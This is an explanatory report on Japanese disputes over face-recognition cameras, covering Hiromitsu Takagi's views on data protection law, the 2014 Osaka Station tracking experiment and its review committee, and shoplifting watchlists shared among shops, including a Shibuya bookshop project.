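# Hiromitsu Takagi on facial recognition and camera surveillance in Japan

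## Takagi, face identification and Japanese data protection law

Hiromitsu Takagi (高木浩光) is a Japanese computer security researcher who also writes on data protection law. He works at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body, and keeps a blog called 高木浩光@自宅の日記, roughly "Hiromitsu Takagi's diary at home". His work is relevant to three Japanese disputes over cameras that recognise faces: an experiment planned for Osaka Station in 2014, lists of suspected shoplifters that shops share with one another, and the cameras that the railway company JR East introduced at its stations in 2021. All three involve Japan's data protection law, chiefly the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which parliament passed in 2003 and has amended several times since.

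In 2014 Takagi was a senior researcher in AIST's secure systems division and one of the five members of the committee that examined the Osaka plan (Kikuchi, Ishii and colleagues, 2014, *調査報告書*). In 2019 he gave the regulator his views on a coming revision of the APPI (Takagi, 2019, *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直しに向けた意見*). In introducing himself, he listed two task forces at JILIS, a Japanese institute for information law, one on online advertising and the other on ways for organisations to compute joint statistics from personal data. He had also been using documents released under freedom of information rules to work out how officials had drafted the APPI. He was still at AIST in January 2025, when he addressed a government study group on the use of data. In a 2025 post on the blog, he had a language model criticise Japan's new AI bill on data protection grounds and remarked that he had been too busy to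 comment on the bill himself (Takagi, 2025, *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる*).

Officials listen to Takagi even though his criticism can be uncomfortable. He told the 2025 study group that Japanese scholars had misunderstood data protection for fifty years.

The other parties to the three disputes have clearer roles. The operators are the railways, shops and research bodies that run the cameras or plan to. The Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), which began work on 1 January 2016, supervises compliance with the APPI. Civil liberties groups, such as the 監視社会を拒否する会 ("association that rejects the surveillance society"), have called on operators to abandon such systems.

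### How face identification works

Face identification (顔識別) means comparing a face on camera with many stored faces to find out whether it belongs to any of them. An official of the Commission, Oboshi (2023), in *犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムを利用する際の留意点*, explained the usual sequence to an audience of businesses:

1. The operator decides whom to look for, for instance people who have committed crimes on the premises, and stores their faces. This stored set is the watchlist.
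2. A camera, typically at an entrance, films everyone who passes.
3. Software turns each face image into a face template, the numbers that let a computer recognise the same face again.
4. The software compares the new template with those on the watchlist.
5. If two templates match, an alarm goes off. A member of staff then normally checks by eye, because the alarm may be wrong.

For the third step, Kikuchi and colleagues describe a simple method. The software locates points p₁, p₂, … pₙ on the filmed face and subtracts the corresponding points m₁, m₂, … mₙ on an average face. The template is the resulting list of differences, p₁ − m₁, p₂ − m₂ and so on, and the software can compute it without the person's name.

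Two pictures of one person never give exactly the same numbers, so the fourth step scores how alike two templates are, and the alarm sounds only if the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the listed people, and no setting avoids both errors. In another talk, *個人情報保護法制等について*, Oboshi (2023) warned that even pairs with high scores are often different people, especially when many people wear masks.

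The size of the crowd matters here as much as the quality of the software. Oboshi found that operators tended to keep a few dozen people on a watchlist, not hundreds. Suppose, for illustration, that a station has 30 faces on its list and 500,000 passers-by a day, and that the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. The expected number of false alarms is 500,000 × 30 × 0.000001, or 15 a day. If one listed person also passes through that day and the system detects him, 15 of the 16 alarms are false.

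Face authentication (顔認証) is a different task, which checks that a person is who they claim to be. Kashiwamura (2022), in *AI 顔認識の衝撃*, gives the example of a phone that compares the face in front of it with the one its owner stored. The phone makes one comparison, with the face of someone who chose to enrol. A camera at a station entrance computes a template for every person who walks in, though nearly all of them are on no list. Oboshi points out that such a camera looks just like an ordinary security camera.

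The Japanese press often uses 顔認証 for both tasks. Protesters against the Osaka experiment did the same in the title of their March 2014 petition. The committee on which Takagi sat used 顔識別 in its report, and the Commission, as regulator, later used the same word in the title of its guidance, *犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムの利用について* (2023). A search found no remarks by Takagi himself on the choice between the two words.

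### What the law asks of an operator

The APPI defines personal information as information about a living person that can identify a specific individual, alone or combined with other information. A clear photograph of a face qualifies, and so does security camera footage if it is sharp enough. The operator need not know the person's name, a point the law professor Hoshi (2017) stressed to the security industry in *防犯カメラの高機能化と法的規制の新たな動向*.

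Anyone who handles personal information in the course of business must specify the purpose of using it as far as possible, keep to that purpose, and notify people of it or publish it. The operator of an ordinary security camera may be exempt from publishing the purpose, because it is obvious from the circumstances. They must also not acquire the information by deceit or other wrongful means. Oboshi's example of improper acquisition was a camera so small or so well built into a display that people cannot tell it is filming.

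Stricter duties apply to personal data, which is personal information held in a searchable database. Raw footage usually does not qualify. Once a shop cuts out the faces of suspected thieves and files them with dates and descriptions, each entry is personal data, and the shop needs the person's consent before giving it to anyone else. The same applies to a fragment such as "man, suit, forties" if it comes from the database. Exceptions include police requests under statutory powers, sharing that is necessary to protect life, body or property when consent is hard to obtain, and joint use (共同利用), which lets named parties share data if they announce the arrangement in advance.

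The law also has a special category of personal information (要配慮個人情報) that, with some exceptions, a business may not even acquire without prior consent. The category includes race, creed, medical history and criminal records. According to Oboshi, it does not cover a video of a theft, because footage that merely shows what looks like a crime is not a record of a conviction or of criminal proceedings. A shop's file on a suspect can thus fall outside the category because no court has dealt with the matter, which is an odd result if the category is meant to protect people from the stigma of crime.

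Face templates gained a firm place in this scheme only with the amending act of 2015, which created the individual identification code, a category of codes, such as passport numbers, that count as personal information in themselves. A template belongs to this category only if the conversion that produces it is good enough to identify a specific individual, according to JIPDEC's *講演「犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムを利用する際の留意点」に関連していただいた主なご質問と回答* (2023), which records answers to audience questions at a seminar by a Japanese foundation for digital policy. The new rules took full effect in 2017. In December 2016 the lawyer Hioki was still preparing companies for them in *改正個人情報保護法全面施行に向けた実務対応概説* (2016), and by the following autumn Hoshi was describing them as the law in force.

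In 2014 no such category existed. The APPI also did not govern the Osaka experiment, because a public research institute was to run it and Japan then had separate acts for private business and for public bodies.

### Takagi's account of what data protection is for

Takagi thinks that reading the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) as a law that protects personal information has done a great deal of harm. His fullest short statement of an alternative is *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (Takagi, 2025), a set of slides he showed the government study group in January 2025. He starts from Article 1 of the APPI, which names "the rights and interests of individuals" as the thing to protect. He argues that "protection of personal information" is only the Japanese counterpart of the European term "data protection", which derives from the German *Datenschutz*, a word that meant protecting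 people from data processing. He would call such a statute a law for making data processing appropriate, and he separates it from the right to privacy altogether.

"Appropriate" here means appropriate for making decisions about people. Takagi uses "decision" to mean treating one person differently from others, in a way that affects that person, based on an assessment of their data. Such a decision is sound if every item of data is relevant to the decision's purpose and as accurate, complete and up to date as that purpose requires, and if the formula or criteria applied to the data are also appropriate.

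His example is a lender who infers a customer's taste in music from her playlist and sets her credit limit accordingly. In his view this is unfair even if taste in music correlates with repayment, because relevant data must have a logical connection to the decision, not just be useful for making it. When he writes that the law should prevent discrimination, he means decisions based on irrelevant data, not hatred of a group. He compares this standard to the test that US courts apply to statutes that treat citizens differently, under which the distinction must bear a rational relation to a legitimate aim.

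On this view, the other rules of data protection are means to that end. A business has to keep to its stated purpose because data that suit one decision may not suit another. The limits on passing data on have the same basis, since nobody can be sure what the recipient will use the data to decide. People have rights to see and correct their data because they are well placed to notice mistakes. Takagi classes confidentiality, freedom from unwanted advertising and the protection of private life as "secondary" interests, which the rules partly serve as a by-product.

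Takagi's case for this is mostly historical. His long series of articles, which includes *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ ⑼* (Takagi, 2024) and *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ⑽* (Takagi, 2025), first traces how the definitions in the Japanese law came about, then looks for the purpose behind them in fifty years of Western literature. He gives great weight to a 1973 American government report, which called for records to be accurate, complete, timely and pertinent so that decisions based on them would be fair. Japan modelled the APPI on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, whose second principle begins with the demand that personal data be relevant to their purposes. Takagi says the widely used Japanese translation turned this into a demand that data be *used within* their purposes. The APPI itself calls on businesses to keep data accurate and current but does not require the data to be relevant. He wants parliament to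 add that requirement, along with a right to stop decisions based on irrelevant data.

Takagi most directly opposes the view that data protection gives people control over information about themselves. In *日本における情報プライバシー権と個人データ保護*, the constitutional lawyer Yamamoto applies a version of this view to a world of permanently connected devices. Someone who streams a film alone in his room cannot hide that from the streaming company. He can still have privacy in the sense of choosing who else gets to know, such as an advertising firm, with systems that hold the company to his choice.

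Takagi thinks this mistakes a means for an end. He says people have no right to have their data passed on only with their consent, and that the APPI's general consent requirement for such transfers is over-regulation. When officials asked consumer groups what harm they had in mind, the groups answered that people must agree to terms to use a service and so cannot really choose. Takagi replies that the groups should be demanding protection from decisions based on irrelevant data. He calls the programme of MyDataJapan, a group that wants individuals to manage their own data, "the logic of the strong", since few consumers could judge the risks however much companies disclosed. The lawyer Ryoji Mori objects that the individual's involvement is an important part of handling data properly, not just a means to it. Takagi accepts this for the rights to see, correct and stop the use of data, which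 he regards as established, but not for consent. Where individuals cannot police the processing, he wants the Commission to step in.

The history is the strongest part of this argument. Relevance comes first in the OECD principle, and it is missing from the Japanese act. But the intentions of the drafters in the 1970s cannot settle what a parliament should protect now, and someone who shares Yamamoto's concern could accept all of the history and still want more than fair decisions. The relevance test is also harder to apply than the playlist example suggests. A lender with good statistics will ask why a proven correlation is not reason enough, and the Commission would have to answer case by case.

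The most relevant part of the theory for cameras is its account of which data the law should cover. On Takagi's reading, data identify a person if they make it possible to single that person out and treat them differently, and the rules should cover data that someone has arranged, or is about to arrange, for systematic use of that kind. They should not cover faces that happen to pass a self-driving car's sensors. Data being turned into statistics should be exempt from several duties, though not the duty to keep them secure, provided the law guarantees that nobody will use them for decisions about individuals. The slides do not discuss watchlists or security cameras.

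Takagi asks whether he and his allies have taken the side of business, evidently because some readers have seen all this as a change of position. He answers that he never objected to statistics as such. In the earlier dispute over travel records from Suica, JR East's fare card, he says the problem was the idea that records stop being personal information once the names are removed, which would have put them beyond legal control.

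## The Osaka Station experiment and face templates without names

On 25 November 2013 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, announced that it would study how people moved through Osaka Station City, the complex of shops and railway facilities at JR Osaka Station. Its stated purpose, in the press release *大規模複合施設における ICT 技術の利用実証実験を大阪ステーションシティで実施* (2013), was to find out whether such data could help staff guide people to safety in a disaster. Planners expected a great earthquake off Japan's southern coast to flood the area around the station with up to two metres of water and strand 180,000 people there. The experiment was to start in April 2014 and run for about two years.

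Newspapers were reporting unease about the images by early December. On 5 March 2014, 監視社会を拒否する会, a group opposed to the surveillance society, demanded that NICT cancel the plan. According to NICT's own chronology, civic groups said that the purpose was vague and that long-term filming without consent gravely violated human rights. They also suspected that giving data to the railway company JR West would be illegal. NICT postponed the experiment on 11 March. The next day, Osaka's city council asked the national government to make NICT consider privacy carefully.

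On 1 April NICT appointed a committee of five: Hiroaki Kikuchi of Meiji University (who became chair), Kaori Ishii of the University of Tsukuba, Masatomo Suzuki of Niigata University, the lawyer Masahiro Kobayashi, and Takagi. Suzuki recognised that a committee chosen by the body it was examining could have only limited independence, so at the first meeting he proposed that the members take no pay and that the papers be public. NICT's minutes of that meeting, *独立行政法人情報通信研究機構映像センサー使用大規模実証実験検討委員会（第 1 回）議事録* (2014), name the speakers, so readers can distinguish Takagi's own arguments from the collective report of October 2014.

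### One passenger's way through the system

NICT chose to recognise the same person at one camera after another, with 92 cameras at 20 places in the building. Its technical outline, *大規模複合施設におけるICT技術の利用実証実験*, explains why it rejected other methods. Counting people doesn't require recognising them, but it only shows how crowded a corridor is, not how long people take to get from one entrance to another. Following a person continuously on camera fails where walls or other obstacles hide them, and would take a great many cameras in so large a building. Tracking phone signals misses anyone whose phone sends none.

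The experiment was meant to compare three ways of recognising people, by their face, their walk, and their general appearance, such as clothes and height. The three differ greatly in how well they single people out. Under ideal conditions, the face software recognised over 90% of people at a setting that confused two strangers once in a billion comparisons. The walk software recognised about 90% at a setting that confused them once in a hundred. If one newcomer is compared with 1,000 people already in the building, the walk software produces about ten false matches on average, and the face software practically none.

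Suppose a woman in her thirties comes in at 10:03. The first camera takes five to ten pictures of her a second and sends them to a computer in the building, which holds them for at most ten seconds in memory that is erased when the power is off. Software gives her a temporary number, tracks her from picture to picture, and computes a template from the best one. It also estimates her sex and age and records the time and place, then deletes the pictures.

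The template, about a megabyte of data, goes over a network to NICT's computers. A program there compares it with the templates of others in the building and, finding no match, gives her a new number. When a second camera films her at 10:04, the program finds the match and adds the second place to her record. It deletes the template when an exit camera films her leaving or, at the latest, overnight while the building is closed. A template therefore lasts from minutes to hours, and if the woman returns the next day, the system treats her as someone new.

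The record of her route remains, showing a woman in her thirties at one place at 10:03 and another at 10:04. NICT planned to keep routes for between a day and a week, until it had turned them into statistics, such as how many people took five to ten minutes from one exit to another. It would mask small counts, and in its example any number up to ten appears only as "10 or fewer". JR West and the company that co-owns the building would receive only the statistics.

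The software compared passengers with one another and had no watchlist, unlike the cameras that JR East introduced in 2021 to look for particular people. NICT planned a first stage at night with volunteers who had consented in writing. The argument was about the second stage, which would involve ordinary passengers during opening hours.

### Whether a template identifies anyone

According to the press release, irreversible processing would turn the images into data from which nobody could restore the picture or identify a specific individual. Takagi questioned the value of this assurance. At the second meeting, recorded in NICT's *独立行政法人情報通信研究機構映像センサー使用大規模実証実験検討委員会（第 2 回）議事録* (2014), he likened the template to the output of a hash function, a calculation that turns data into a code and cannot be run backwards. Kikuchi replied that a template was less secure because it records how a face differs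 from an average face, which makes it possible to reconstruct part of the picture. Takagi accepted the correction but said that either kind of code could be used to tell individuals apart. By the July meeting, Kikuchi had seen an example of the extracted points drawn as an image, found it very hard to recognise anyone by eye, and was content with the word "irreversible". Takagi noted that the word meant only that the original picture could not be restored.

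NICT denied that its templates identified "a specific individual", the wording of the act that covered independent administrative institutions such as NICT. It did not deny that the templates could distinguish people, which was their purpose. The act defined personal information much as the APPI did, so data also counted as personal information if matching them with other information would identify someone.

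Japanese lawyers had usually read those words as requiring that one can tell who the person is. In December 2013 a government working group gave the name 識別非特定情報 (distinguished but unnamed data) to data known to concern one particular person without showing who that person is. On the usual reading NICT had a respectable case, because it would know that the same person had passed two cameras but nothing about who that person was.

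Takagi told the June meeting that "specific" could originally have meant just "one single" person, but that in Japanese law it had come to mean knowing who the person is. The older sense is close to his 2025 account, which centres on singling people out, but in 2014 he did not argue only for that sense. Kobayashi thought it clear that a system holds personal information, whether a picture or a number, if it can recognise a person who comes back. In July Takagi pointed out that the law could also be read the other way, since a template by itself does not identify a specific person. NICT's working table for that meeting had marked templates as personal information. The August version marked them "○/×", yes or no, with both readings in the notes.

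The final report agrees with Kobayashi, but its argument is longer. Kikuchi and colleagues first trace what happens to the data over time. As long as the woman's picture exists, NICT can match her template with it, and the template is personal information. Ten seconds later the picture is gone, and the link to her seems to be gone too. When another camera films her, there is a new picture and a new template. The new template matches the old one, so the old one again belongs to a recognisable person until the new picture is gone ten seconds later. If only one camera ever films a passenger, that passenger's template never matches another.

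The usual test of matching does not fit this case because it assumes that an organisation holds two definite pieces of data at the same time, and here one of them does not exist yet. The committee's answer was to judge the whole operation and its supporting information system over the whole time it runs, instead of judging each piece of data at each moment. NICT makes every template to compare it with later ones, and has designed the system so that the comparison picks out a person. Templates should therefore count as personal information even after the picture is gone, including those that are never matched. The same goes for a route as long as the template behind it exists.

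Without such a rule, an operator could recognise the same people every day for years and stay outside the law by deleting each picture after ten seconds. That is a strong reason to want the rule, but a weaker reason to think the act already contained it. The committee conceded that nobody had so far read the act as covering data that distinguished people without naming them. It said its own interpretation went rather further than earlier ones, and it left to parliament anything that interpretation could not cover. Parliament dealt with face templates the following year, when it created the individual identification code.

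The committee addressed a similar difficulty with the ten-second pictures by considering what passengers can see. People who walk past a camera assume that it is recording and cannot check that the picture is deleted. The committee would therefore treat the pictures as personal information at least until the operator has explained what happens to them. If some special fact puts data outside the law's scope, the operator should disclose it, because the operator is the one who knows it.

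### Images and privacy in a public place

Besides the data protection issues, a passenger might sue under the civil code for a violation of the right to one's image (肖像権) or of privacy. The right to one's image goes back to a 1969 judgment about police photographs of a student demonstration, in which the Supreme Court recognised a freedom not to be photographed without consent and without good reason. In 2005 the court set out a test for such cases between private parties. Judges consider who was photographed, what they were doing, where, why and how the picture was taken, and whether it was necessary, and then decide whether the intrusion goes beyond what people must put up with in social life.

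The committee saw little problem for NICT under this right. It doubted whether holding an image in volatile memory for a few seconds legally counts as photography, and thought the intrusion trivial if it does. Unlike a portrait, a template expresses nothing of a person's character, so any complaint about it belongs under privacy.

The passenger has a better case there. Kikuchi and colleagues found that the law protects people's interest in not having their face templates taken without good reason. People can't change their faces the way they change passwords, and someone who obtained a leaked template could track its owner by comparing it with templates computed from cameras elsewhere. Routes deserve protection too, because an unusual route may identify a person, and JR West could compare it with its own security camera footage and fare card records. The committee added that many people dislike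 having their movements recorded even if nobody learns whose they are, and that this feeling itself merits legal protection.

The committee drew on a 1994 Osaka District Court ruling about privacy in public places. The case concerned 15 cameras that police had installed in Airin, a district of day labourers in the city. The court held that people do not give up all privacy by going outdoors, and ordered the police to remove one camera that could show who entered and left a base used by particular people. The committee also drew on a Supreme Court case about advertising announcements on Osaka's underground. One judge in that case agreed that the passenger should lose, but wrote of a "captive audience". People who need a train likewise cannot easily avoid Osaka Station. The committee concluded that the owners' right to run their building did not in itself justify reducing passengers' privacy.

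An obvious objection is that such short-lived data would harm nobody, since no person would look at the pictures, a computer would delete them within seconds, and by the next day nobody could connect a route with a face. Takagi replied in June by citing the Airin judgment, which had also said that the police were not ordinarily allowed to record people merely to prevent crime. He argued that if recording is a problem because someone can check afterwards who was there, templates are a problem for the same reason. He added that the system would in one respect be more intrusive than ordinary footage, which is scattered, because it would give each person a number and put the numbers in a database. Kobayashi answered that security cameras at the time were already networked and searchable in practice.

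The objection holds for the pictures, and the committee largely accepted it in that case. It is less convincing for templates, which last long enough for a thief or a dishonest insider to copy them. The risk then depends on whether the operator really deletes them, and Suzuki had remarked at the first meeting that outsiders could not verify this and had only the operator's word for it.

Takagi also distinguished two kinds of unease. Some people were mistaken about the plan, and explanation could remove their fears. Japan Press Weekly (2014), for instance, reported that NICT would build a database of the building's users by collecting their face images, though the plan was to delete the images almost at once. Others might understand the system and still not want it to analyse their movements, and Takagi said the committee needed a separate answer for them. He suggested that people who think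 they may be on camera might hold back from what they would otherwise do. Kobayashi did not think this "chilling effect" had yet become a legal right, and the final report found no empirical evidence on whether such cameras cause it.

### Lawful, on conditions

The committee nevertheless found that the experiment would not unlawfully violate passengers' privacy. It weighed the privacy interest in templates and routes against the purpose of the research. Face recognition worked in the laboratory but less well in changing light and dense crowds. The station had both, with more than 800,000 passengers a day, and what researchers learned there might save lives. The committee considered the intrusion small because the data would be kept only briefly, with no human access, and filming would last only a few days to a week each season, after an initial trial with volunteers.

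The committee's reasoning about consent is weak. It assumed that people who use the building have agreed in general terms to security cameras, and that this agreement might cover filming for disaster research. But it had also found that passengers can hardly avoid the building, and agreement means little when the alternative is missing a train. The committee did not extend the assumed consent to face templates and routes, so its conclusion about those rests on the research purpose and the safeguards.

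Takagi had insisted on exactly that limit. At the first meeting, speaking as a researcher at a state institute himself, he said that freedom of research deserved the greatest possible protection, and that the law should sometimes tolerate research that would otherwise be somewhat unlawful if the benefit to society is large. But he worried about NICT's justification. If a state institute went ahead on the ground that the plan raised "no problem under current law", private companies could do the same thing for profit, whereas an exception for research would not allow them to.

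In July Kikuchi asked whether the members agreed that the experiment could proceed. Takagi answered 不同意 ("I do not agree"). He thought that academic research could only just justify the plan, and he would not approve it without a guarantee that JR West would use the statistics only to test their value in disasters. This demand was stricter than the law on statistics, since figures about crowds are not personal information and an institute can normally hand them over freely. Takagi argued that if only research excuses collecting the data, its by-products should not be used for anything else. When Kobayashi saw no need to settle some of the finer legal points, because NICT would take the same precautions in any case, Takagi replied that it was important to record *why* the experiment was permissible.

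The report met Takagi's main demand. Under their contract with NICT, the owners could use the statistics for any purpose both sides agreed on. The committee asked that the contract name the purposes as evacuation and similar safety measures, and tests of whether the data help with them. It also asked that a research or commissioning agreement cover the transfer. NICT's *独立行政法人情報通信研究機構映像センサー使用大規模実証実験検討委員会（第 5 回）議事録* (2014) records Takagi saying at the last meeting that once such an arrangement was firmly in place, it mattered less how thoroughly NICT had anonymised the figures. The final report bears his name and those of the other four members. It contains no dissenting opinion, although Suzuki had suggested in April that members could add minority views under their own names.

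The most awkward of the other safeguards was a way to avoid being filmed. An unsigned draft of August 2014 had described letting people opt out as nearly unworkable. The system must recognise people to leave them out of the analysis, so they would first have to supply a photograph or a video of themselves walking. Otherwise they would have to report afterwards where they had been and when, so that NICT could find and delete the route. The committee left the method open but suggested running the experiment in only part of the building at a time, so that people who objected could walk through another part.

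The committee also wanted passengers to be able to tell the experiment's cameras from security cameras. Each should carry a sign, and NICT should cover it or otherwise make clear when it was off. Like the APPI, the act forbade improper acquisition, and the committee thought that letting people mistake these cameras for security cameras would be close to secret filming. NICT was also to explain the risk of identification in advance, perhaps at a booth in the station, tighten security, audit its own logs and publish the results. Published audits would partly answer Suzuki's complaint about verification, though the public would still have to rely on NICT's own account, even if it was better documented.

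The committee wrote that NICT could not escape the criticism that it had misjudged the effect on privacy and failed in its duty, as a public body, to account for what it was doing. If a private university had run the same experiment for academic research, the APPI would have exempted it from the duties of a business, but the act for public institutions gave NICT no equivalent exemption. The committee called this seriously unbalanced and wanted legislation to correct it.

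In a September 2014 plan, NICT limited its next tests to volunteers. It was considering five rounds up to March 2016, at night and in areas closed to the public, with five or six people in the first round and about 50 in each later round.

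## Lists of shoplifting suspects shared between shops

In the spring of 2014, while NICT was postponing its experiment, newspapers reported that Japanese shops were already making longer-term use of face templates, to remember particular customers and warn other shops about them.

A search found no comment by Takagi on shared lists of shoplifting suspects, though he may have made one. It is therefore unknown whether he objects to the sharing itself, its scope, the lack of notice, errors in the lists, or one shop acting on another's report about a customer. His general account of data protection offers some tests for a shared list, but the conclusions this report draws from them are not his.

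### The 115 shops

By April 2014, 115 supermarkets and convenience stores run by 50 operators had installed the same anti-shoplifting system, according to the South China Morning Post's *115 Japanese stores sharing customers' facial data*. A software company in Nagoya had started selling it the previous October. The shops were in the Tokyo area, and some belonged to franchisees of major convenience store chains.

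The shops' cameras filmed every customer. If someone stole something, or made a complaint the shop thought unreasonable, the system turned the footage into a template, filed it under a category such as "shoplifter" or "complainer", and sent it to the company's server. Other shops could not look at the picture, but if the same person walked into one, the system alerted the staff in a way only they would notice. It is unclear how long an entry lasted or how many thefts the system prevented.

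Stickers told customers that face recognition cameras were in use, but not that the shops shared the data. A Japan Times editorial (2014) called this an invasion of privacy and thought it contrary to the intention of the APPI. *Facial Recognition Data Shared Among 115 Stores*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a representative of the software company defending the practice: "We just responded to the needs of the stores". That is a reasonable answer about thieves, but it does not explain why a shop should warn its competitors about people who complain, which is lawful.

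The law was less clear in 2014 than the editorial suggests, since a template without a name raised the same doubt that NICT's committee considered that summer. But the shops were in a weaker position than NICT because the customers' pictures evidently still existed and someone could match them with the templates.

### The retailers' case

The main advocate of sharing is the non-profit National Shoplifting Prevention Organization (全国万引犯罪防止機構). In March 2017 an international conference on shoplifting called on it and the retail trade to quickly prepare a system that uses face recognition to share information about thieves. Identity Week reported that the organisation was considering a common database where shops would enter suspects, so that other shops in the same trade, or nearby shops in a different one, could watch for them. The organisation's director general, Ko Fukui, put the cost of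 shoplifting at about ¥460 billion a year and called it a matter of "life or death for small businesses".

Kikuma (2021), a director of the organisation, gave a fuller account in *高度化する防犯カメラの活用事例*. Police recorded 2.44 million crimes in 2000 and 614,000 in 2020. Recorded shoplifting fell much less, from about 113,000 cases to 87,000, so its share of all recorded crime rose from 4.6% to 14.2%. For bookshops, she cited a 2008 survey that put losses from theft at 1.41% of sales, far more than a typical bookshop's profit margin, or ¥19.3 billion a year nationwide. She also said the problem used to be children who took comics on impulse, but is now habitual thieves who take expensive specialist books and sell them online.

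These figures show that theft is a heavy burden on a trade with thin margins, but they don't show that it is increasing. Recorded shoplifting peaked at 158,000 cases in 2004 and had fallen by 45% by 2020. Its share of crime grew because other crimes fell faster. Recorded cases leave out thefts that nobody notices or reports, and some trades have seen a real increase. In Ibaraki, a prefecture north-east of Tokyo, recorded thefts from drugstores rose from 274 in 2015 to 497 in 2024, while shoplifting as a whole declined, according to the prefecture's *ドラッグストアにおける万引き防止対策の指針* (2025). The guide attributes the rise to organised groups that have been stealing in bulk from drugstores all over Japan. A warning would be most useful to shops that these groups have not yet visited.

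Hiroshi Miyashita, a privacy scholar at Chuo University, objected to the organisation's plan as disproportionate. He told the press that one has to compare the aim with the violation of rights needed to achieve it. IAPP quotes him as concluding that this way of preventing shoplifting is "too much of a privacy risk".

### How joint use replaces consent

A shop that wants to share an entry from its watchlist would normally need the listed person's consent, which a thief is unlikely to give. The exception for police requests does not cover sharing with another shop. The exception for protecting property requires a shop to judge each transfer separately, as the Commission notes in its 2023 guidance, so the shop cannot share entries automatically. A shop may also hire a software or security company to process its data, but that contract covers only work done for that shop and does not allow the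 company to give the shop's list to another shop.

That leaves joint use. The consent rule applies when a business gives personal data to a "third party", and the APPI does not count the members of a joint-use group as third parties to one another. In return, they must notify people of five things in advance, or make them easy to find out:

1. that the group shares personal data;
2. which items of data it shares;
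3. who belongs to the group;
4. what the members will use the data for;
5. who is responsible for managing the data, with an address and, for a company, the name of its representative.

When Kikuma spoke in 2021, the version of the rule then in force required only the responsible party's name. No authority has to approve the arrangement.

Based on the reported facts, the 115 shops could not have relied on joint use unless their operators had announced the sharing somewhere other than on the stickers. Even with a full announcement, customers would learn only that a list exists, not whether they are on it.

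### Three bookshops in Shibuya

The organisation tried to meet these conditions with a project in Shibuya, a busy commercial district of Tokyo. Three bookshops took part: Keibundo, Taiseido, and Maruzen & Junkudo. Kikuma reported on the 22 months from August 2019 to May 2021.

The list was for people who had *certainly* stolen or committed another crime in one of the three shops. The shop where the crime happened supplied the entry, which contained the date and time, the loss, a description of the person, a camera image and the face template. The other two shops then added the entry to their own systems. Only the shop that supplied the entry and the project's secretariat held the person's name. The secretariat supervised the shops' security and dealt with complaints, and an outside committee reviewed how the project was running. Its members were a lawyer, a law professor, an executive of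 JIPDEC and a consumer adviser. Kikuma mentions a procedure for erasing entries but no retention period.

| Period | People listed | Incidents | Returned | Deterred | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 – July 2020 | 40 | 53 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| August 2020 – May 2021 | 35 | 51 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 104 | 29 | 22 | 15 |

Kikuma gives a return rate of 27.8%, evidently by dividing the number of people who came back by the number of incidents. If she counted nobody twice, 39% of the 75 people listed came back. Some did so more than a year later, which is an argument for keeping entries at least that long.

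Masks made the software much worse at recognising faces during the pandemic. It improved sharply after an upgrade in mid-April 2021, and nine of the 29 returns date from April and May of that year. The organisation concluded that the software had probably missed many earlier visits. That is plausible, but a few very active thieves could also explain part of the increase, since the shops recorded seven incidents in May but listed only one new person.

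It is harder to tell how much theft the list prevented. The shops deterred or caught 37 people, more than the 29 listed people who returned. In August 2019 they caught four people although nobody on the list had come back, so ordinary vigilance must account for some of the successes. Kikuma says the project reduced losses but not by how much, and she doesn't report how many false alarms or wrongful listings there were. She acknowledges that staff could suspect the wrong person, since customers sometimes stay in the shop holding goods they have paid for, and she wanted staff to tell each other when this happens.

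The organisation hoped to recruit more bookshops in Shibuya and then expand to other districts. Kikuma also worried that others might copy the project without its safeguards.

### A customer listed by mistake

This invented case uses the Shibuya arrangement. Ms Kato buys a book for ¥4,000 in shop A and keeps browsing with it in her hand. A clerk who did not see her pay sees her put it in her bag. The clerk checks the footage from that aisle and lists her as a thief. Shops B and C add her template to their systems.

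On Tuesday she walks into shop B and the alarm goes off. An employee compares her with the stored picture, sees that they match, and follows her around the shop. On Friday the same thing happens in shop C. The visual check is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but it is useless here because the software has correctly recognised someone who should not be on the list.

Ms Kato first has to find out why people are following her. If she has read the shops' announcement, she knows whom to ask. The Commission advises operators to explain in plain words that people can ask whether they are on the watchlist. Shops B and C do not have her name, so she may have to give them a photograph of her face to search with. An innocent person might well hesitate to give one to a shop that suspects her of theft.

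The right to see an entry covers what the APPI calls retained personal data (保有個人データ), meaning personal data that the operator has the power to disclose, correct and delete. An exception applies to data whose existence must stay secret, for instance because revealing it would endanger someone's life or property or encourage wrongdoing. The Commission's example is a terrorism-prevention list of people whom a camera has shown carrying something dangerous. If the exception applies, the operator answers that it holds no retained personal data on the person, so someone on the list may get the same answer as someone who is not. The Commission wants operators to be cautious about using this exception and does not extend its example to shoplifting, so a shop that claimed it over a minor theft would have a weak case.

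If shop A confirms the entry, Ms Kato can show her receipt and demand that the shop correct or delete the entry, because the APPI gives people this right over untrue data. She can also demand that a shop stop using or erase data that it obtained or used unlawfully or no longer needs. A 2015 amendment made it clear that people can enforce these demands in court. She is in a stronger position if the entry records a theft on a particular day, which her receipt disproves, than if it records an impression such as "suspicious behaviour".

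Shops B and C have their own copies of the entry, so deleting it in shop A is not enough. The responsible party named in the announcement should have those copies deleted too. If the shops had shared the list without announcing it, as in 2014, Ms Kato might clear her name in one shop and still set off alarms in 114 others.

### Suspicion and criminal records

The press reported fears that the organisation's plan would link sensitive data to criminal records. According to both Oboshi and the Commission's guidance, footage of an apparent theft falls outside the special category of data that a business needs consent to acquire.

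This reading has a practical reason, since otherwise the owner of any ordinary camera that happened to film a theft would have needed the thief's permission to collect the data. But a shop's record can easily cross into the protected category. A cabinet order under the APPI extends the category to arrests, searches, detention, prosecution and juvenile proceedings, so it covers people whom no court has convicted. A note that someone "took a book on 3 June" would fall into the category only if the shop added something like "arrested on 3 June". The shop could record the arrest without consent if this were necessary to protect property and consent were hard to obtain, but the Commission again urges caution. None of the five items that the Shibuya bookshops shared was about police action.

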